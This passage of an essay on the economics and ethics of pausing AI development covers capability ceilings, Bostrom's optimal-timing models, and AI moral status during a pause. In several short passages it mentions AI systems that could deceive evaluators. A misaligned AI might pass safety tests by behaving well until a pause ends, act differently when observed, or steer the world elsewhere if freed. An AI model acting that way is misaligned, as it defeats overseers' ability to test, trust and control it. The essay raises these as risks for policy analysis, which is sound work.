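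AI agents could be even more valuable in a crisis. An agent could tell a leader how a rival would likely react to a threat, or search thousands of possible agreements for one that both sides would prefer to fighting. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention AI-assisted inspections of data centers. An agent might be able to read a rival's records, confirm that no forbidden training had taken place, and reveal nothing else.

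Neither China nor the United States would trust such an inspector if it did whatever the other wanted. Both countries would need to test the agent and be confident that it would follow the agreement even if one of them ordered it to lie. Forecasting has a similar problem, because an agent that helps one leader avoid a war could help another choose the best moment to start one. Who benefits depends partly on who gets access and how quickly cautious institutions can adopt the tools.

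### Does obedience make the period last?

Obedient agents wouldn't build stronger successors against their operators' wishes, which removes one way the period could end. But the operators themselves want stronger successors. Leading companies already use agents to develop better AI, and they could hand over more of the work if the agents were more reliable. Misbehavior has also been one of the few things that made companies wait. OpenAI would not have had this reason to delay training in September if its model had been perfectly obedient. So without outside limits, obedience probably makes the period safer but shorter.

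If governments enforced a capability ceiling, obedient agents would probably make the period last longer, because governments would have to restrain only people, who need large numbers of chips to break the agreement. Agents that refused to help anyone exceed the ceiling would be better still, provided that no single operator could train them to stop refusing.

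## How long would it be worth waiting?

Even a well-enforced capability ceiling would probably last only as long as the governments that agreed to it thought the wait was worthwhile, because any that didn't would have a reason to leave. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be if people built it now, how quickly research makes it safer, and what people lose each year without it. If only people alive today count, many plausible assumptions favor pausing for months or a few years once human-level AI exists. A wait of decades makes more sense if future generations count too, or if AI below superintelligence already provides most of the benefits.

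### A worked case

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research would reduce this to 0.2 × e^(−0.5*t*) after *t* years, a fall of about 39% a year. Suppose also that each year of delay costs 1% of the value at stake. Waiting pays as long as the risk is falling by more than one percentage point a year. It stops paying when

0.1 × e^(−0.5*t*) = 0.01, so *t* = 2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6 years.

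By then, the delay has cut the risk from 20% to 2% and lost 4.6% of the value. Another year would lose a further 1% and cut the risk by only 0.8 percentage points.

More generally, if the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *k*, and each year of delay costs a share *c* of the value, the best wait is

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*p* × *k* / *c*),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

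| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Yearly cost of delay | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 39% | 1% | 4.6 years | 2% |
| 20% | About 10% | 1% | 6.9 years | 10% |
| 20% | About 5% | 1% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 39% | 0.1% | 9.2 years | 0.2% |
| 20% | About 10% | 0.1% | 30 years | 1% |
| 5% | 39% | 1% | 1.8 years | 2% |

Up to a point, slower safety research makes a longer wait worthwhile, because it takes more time to make the launch reasonably safe. But if research is slow enough, waiting improves safety too little to be worth it.

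The first and last rows show how a deal could come under strain. If one government put the risk at 20% and the other put it at 5%, the second would want to stop waiting almost three years before the first. It might stay in the deal anyway, since leaving could restart a dangerous race, but it would have little reason to agree to an extension.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to calculate how long it would be best to wait. The paper counts only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including aging. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

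The simplest version of the model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

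which is true for any *x* below 97%. This is only the break-even point against never launching, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

People could also wait for safety research, so the next version chooses a launch date. Until then, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which matches the 40 years they have left on average. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for different starting risks:

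| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 39% a year, as in the worked case, the same model gives a wait of 2.9 years instead of 4.6, because it penalizes delay more heavily.

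Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year probably overstates the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate gets the average lifespan right but puts too many deaths in the next few years, when most people alive today will still be fairly young. With a death rate close to the real one, the 2.6-year wait in the table becomes about four years. The correction matters less for a delay of several decades, because today's population would be much older by the end of it.

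### Discounting and better lives

Some people care less about benefits the further off they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. At that rate, a successful launch makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, and the highest risk at which launching is no worse than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting therefore favors waiting, as long as a year of life after the launch is no better than a year before it.

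If life after the launch would be much better, impatient people want it sooner. Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Adding these assumptions one at a time changes the best wait considerably:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
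| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 76 years |
| Also, life is twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| Also risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |

The long waits are mostly in the last column, where superintelligence is very dangerous and safety research is slow. Someone who believes both can accept the whole model and still want a decades-long pause.

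### Why hurry first and pause later?

Safety research may not progress steadily. Before human-level AI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and have it help with the research. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

If AI at this level existed now and the risk was 20%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. That would cut the risk to about 10%, and another year would cut it by only half a percentage point more. If the AI was five years away but people could somehow build it immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had waited for the AI to arrive and launched it at once.

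The argument for pausing when safety research is most productive is convincing, but the 1.3-year figure comes directly from the assumptions. Many of the best pauses in this version last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, exactly the points at which safety progress is assumed to slow down. Nobody knows whether the productive phase would last sixteen months or ten years. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year even with help from expert-level AI.

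Hurrying is also a bad idea if nobody can stop at the right point, and governments can't yet verify a pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that today's leads are a few months, so a rival could catch up before the productive phase is over.

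### A date or a test?

People can decide how long to pause as they learn more about the risk. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows the starting risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99% and averages 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail the test. People launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones.

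Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one scenario, it increases the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, where safety research stays productive for longer, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and people accept slightly more risk. Even with testing, the average risk at launch is between 4% and 21% across all eight scenarios, which many people would find appalling.

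A pause that ended when a system passed agreed tests would be better than one with a fixed end date, provided the tests worked. But the parties would have to agree on what the results meant, and a misaligned AI might pass by behaving well until the pause ended. A fixed date is a cruder rule, but the parties would have much less to argue about.

### Whose interests count?

The best launch date differs even among people alive today. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die during a long pause, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose if a launch goes badly. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors an earlier launch. One reply is that people who have lived about seventy years have had a full life, so the young, who have more to lose, should count for more. Bostrom rejects this because old age might stop being unpleasant if superintelligence restored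 people's health. Even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would not give up more than a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. Suppose a million years of civilization are at stake, so a year's delay loses only a millionth of the value. With the other numbers from the worked case, the best wait is 23 years. If the risk fell by about 10% a year instead of 39%, the best wait would be 99 years. Waiting forever would still be a mistake, as long as superintelligence would be worth having and safety research kept making progress.

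Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Replying to critics, he wrote that he doesn't endorse this narrower view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible position.

This doesn't satisfy Olle Häggström, who fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people would be horrified by taking a large risk of extinction for a chance to live for a thousand years. The model measures how long and how well people live, but people also care about their descendants and about the world continuing to exist. He also criticizes the paper for not mentioning consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a superintelligence launched by one company would put everyone at risk, whether or not they agreed. He would require the consent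 of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom replied to a similar objection that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. A pause also raises the question of consent, since people who will die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to wait. But the two cases aren't equal, because a government can end a mistaken pause and nobody can reverse extinction.

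### Other dangers and broken agreements

Dangers that superintelligence might reduce, such as pandemics and wars, limit how long it would be worth waiting, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. If these dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, a year's delay would reduce the future's expected value by at least 0.1%, however long that future might be. The 23-year wait would then shrink to about nine years, and the 99-year wait to about 30.

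In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also compares dangers that accumulate every year with the single risk of launching. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques could backfire. For example, a company that would refuse to launch at a 60% risk might go ahead if a new technique reduced it to 30%.

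The AI available during the pause could make the world more dangerous. In Bostrom's model, if human-level AI existed now and doubled the death rate, the best pause at a starting risk of 20% would shorten from 1.3 years to under seven months.

The chance that an agreement collapses also adds to the risk of waiting. If that chance is 5% each year, and the race that followed would add 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, each year of waiting carries about 1 percentage point more risk. This shortens the wait in the worked case from 4.6 to 3.2 years. The race could add a lot of risk because chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, in which case AI would advance faster than before once the pause ended. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander weighs the falling risk from AI against the other dangers and concludes that the delay should last decades, not centuries.

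A pause might also last much longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they were neither old nor ill. Competition would usually prevent this, but an international body with no rivals could keep postponing the launch.

### Benefits before superintelligence

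The case for a short pause is weaker if people can get most of the benefits while they wait. Bostrom's main results assume that death rates stay the same until the launch. If human-level AI existed now and immediately reduced death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be almost 15 years.

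Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall so quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. But expecting a breakthrough could justify waiting. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths during a 50-year delay than in ten years at today's death rates.

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on benefits of this kind. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s, and a dividend supports the many people who lose their jobs. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035 in such a world, and thinks people would probably conquer aging by 2100. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

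These cures come from a story about what could go right, so they are weak evidence about what AI would achieve. Still, they account for much of the gap between a pause of about a year and one of a decade or more. They would also help a pause last, because voters who were getting healthier and richer would have much less reason to demand superintelligence.

### What would people owe the AIs?

None of these calculations count the interests of the AIs. Bostrom deliberately sets aside the possibility that digital minds have moral status (that their interests matter for their own sake). *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that otherwise praises the plan, objects that the plan's main text gives a detailed economic account of the pause but no moral one. Under the plan, minds equal to top human experts would be "held in place for human convenience" for several years.

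Nobody knows whether such AIs would have moral status. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) points out that even some skeptics recommend caution. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, thinks conscious AI is far off and may be impossible, but that it would be unwise to rule it out.

Even a small probability that AIs matter morally could be important, because there might be so many of them. If a billion AIs worked for ten years, they would accumulate ten billion years of existence, more than all living people do in a year. Even a 1% chance that they mattered as much as people would make this equivalent, on average, to 100 million years of human life. Whether this counts against a pause depends on what those years would be like, since a longer pause would not be worse for the AIs if they had good lives.

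How people would treat the AIs during a pause also matters. Declining to make a mind more intelligent doesn't obviously wrong it, just as nobody wrongs an ordinary person by failing to turn them into a genius. Confining a mind, watching everything it does and forcing it to work are much harder to justify. But a company racing to superintelligence might do all of these things too, with fewer protections for the AIs, so the objection isn't specific to a pause.

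Quarantine is a useful comparison. Governments sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong because they might carry a deadly disease. They then owe those people decent treatment, regular checks on whether the danger is real, and release when it has passed. The AI Futures Project's plan includes some similar protections. AIs could refuse unpleasant tasks and be paid, and people would preserve models instead of deleting them. Forethought's *Project Ideas* suggests that companies could begin preserving their most advanced models now, without first learning what AIs experience or want.

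*What Plan A Cannot Verify* replies that humans alone would design these protections, mainly to make the AIs cooperate. The scenario concedes in a footnote that the AIs would steer the world elsewhere if they could. The essay calls for a published standard of conduct that applies to people as well as AIs, so that an AI could earn trust through its behavior. It doesn't call the pause wrong or argue that AIs should have power just because they are intelligent. Such a standard would be fairer than indefinite confinement, but good behavior under observation is poor evidence of what an AI would do once free. Asking the AIs whether they accept their situation has a similar weakness, since developers could train them to say yes.

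The most cautious way to avoid wronging such minds would be to stop before creating them. That favors pausing near today's level of AI rather than at the level of top experts, although today's systems might have some moral status too. But people would then have to wait longer for the cures that make a long pause easier to accept.
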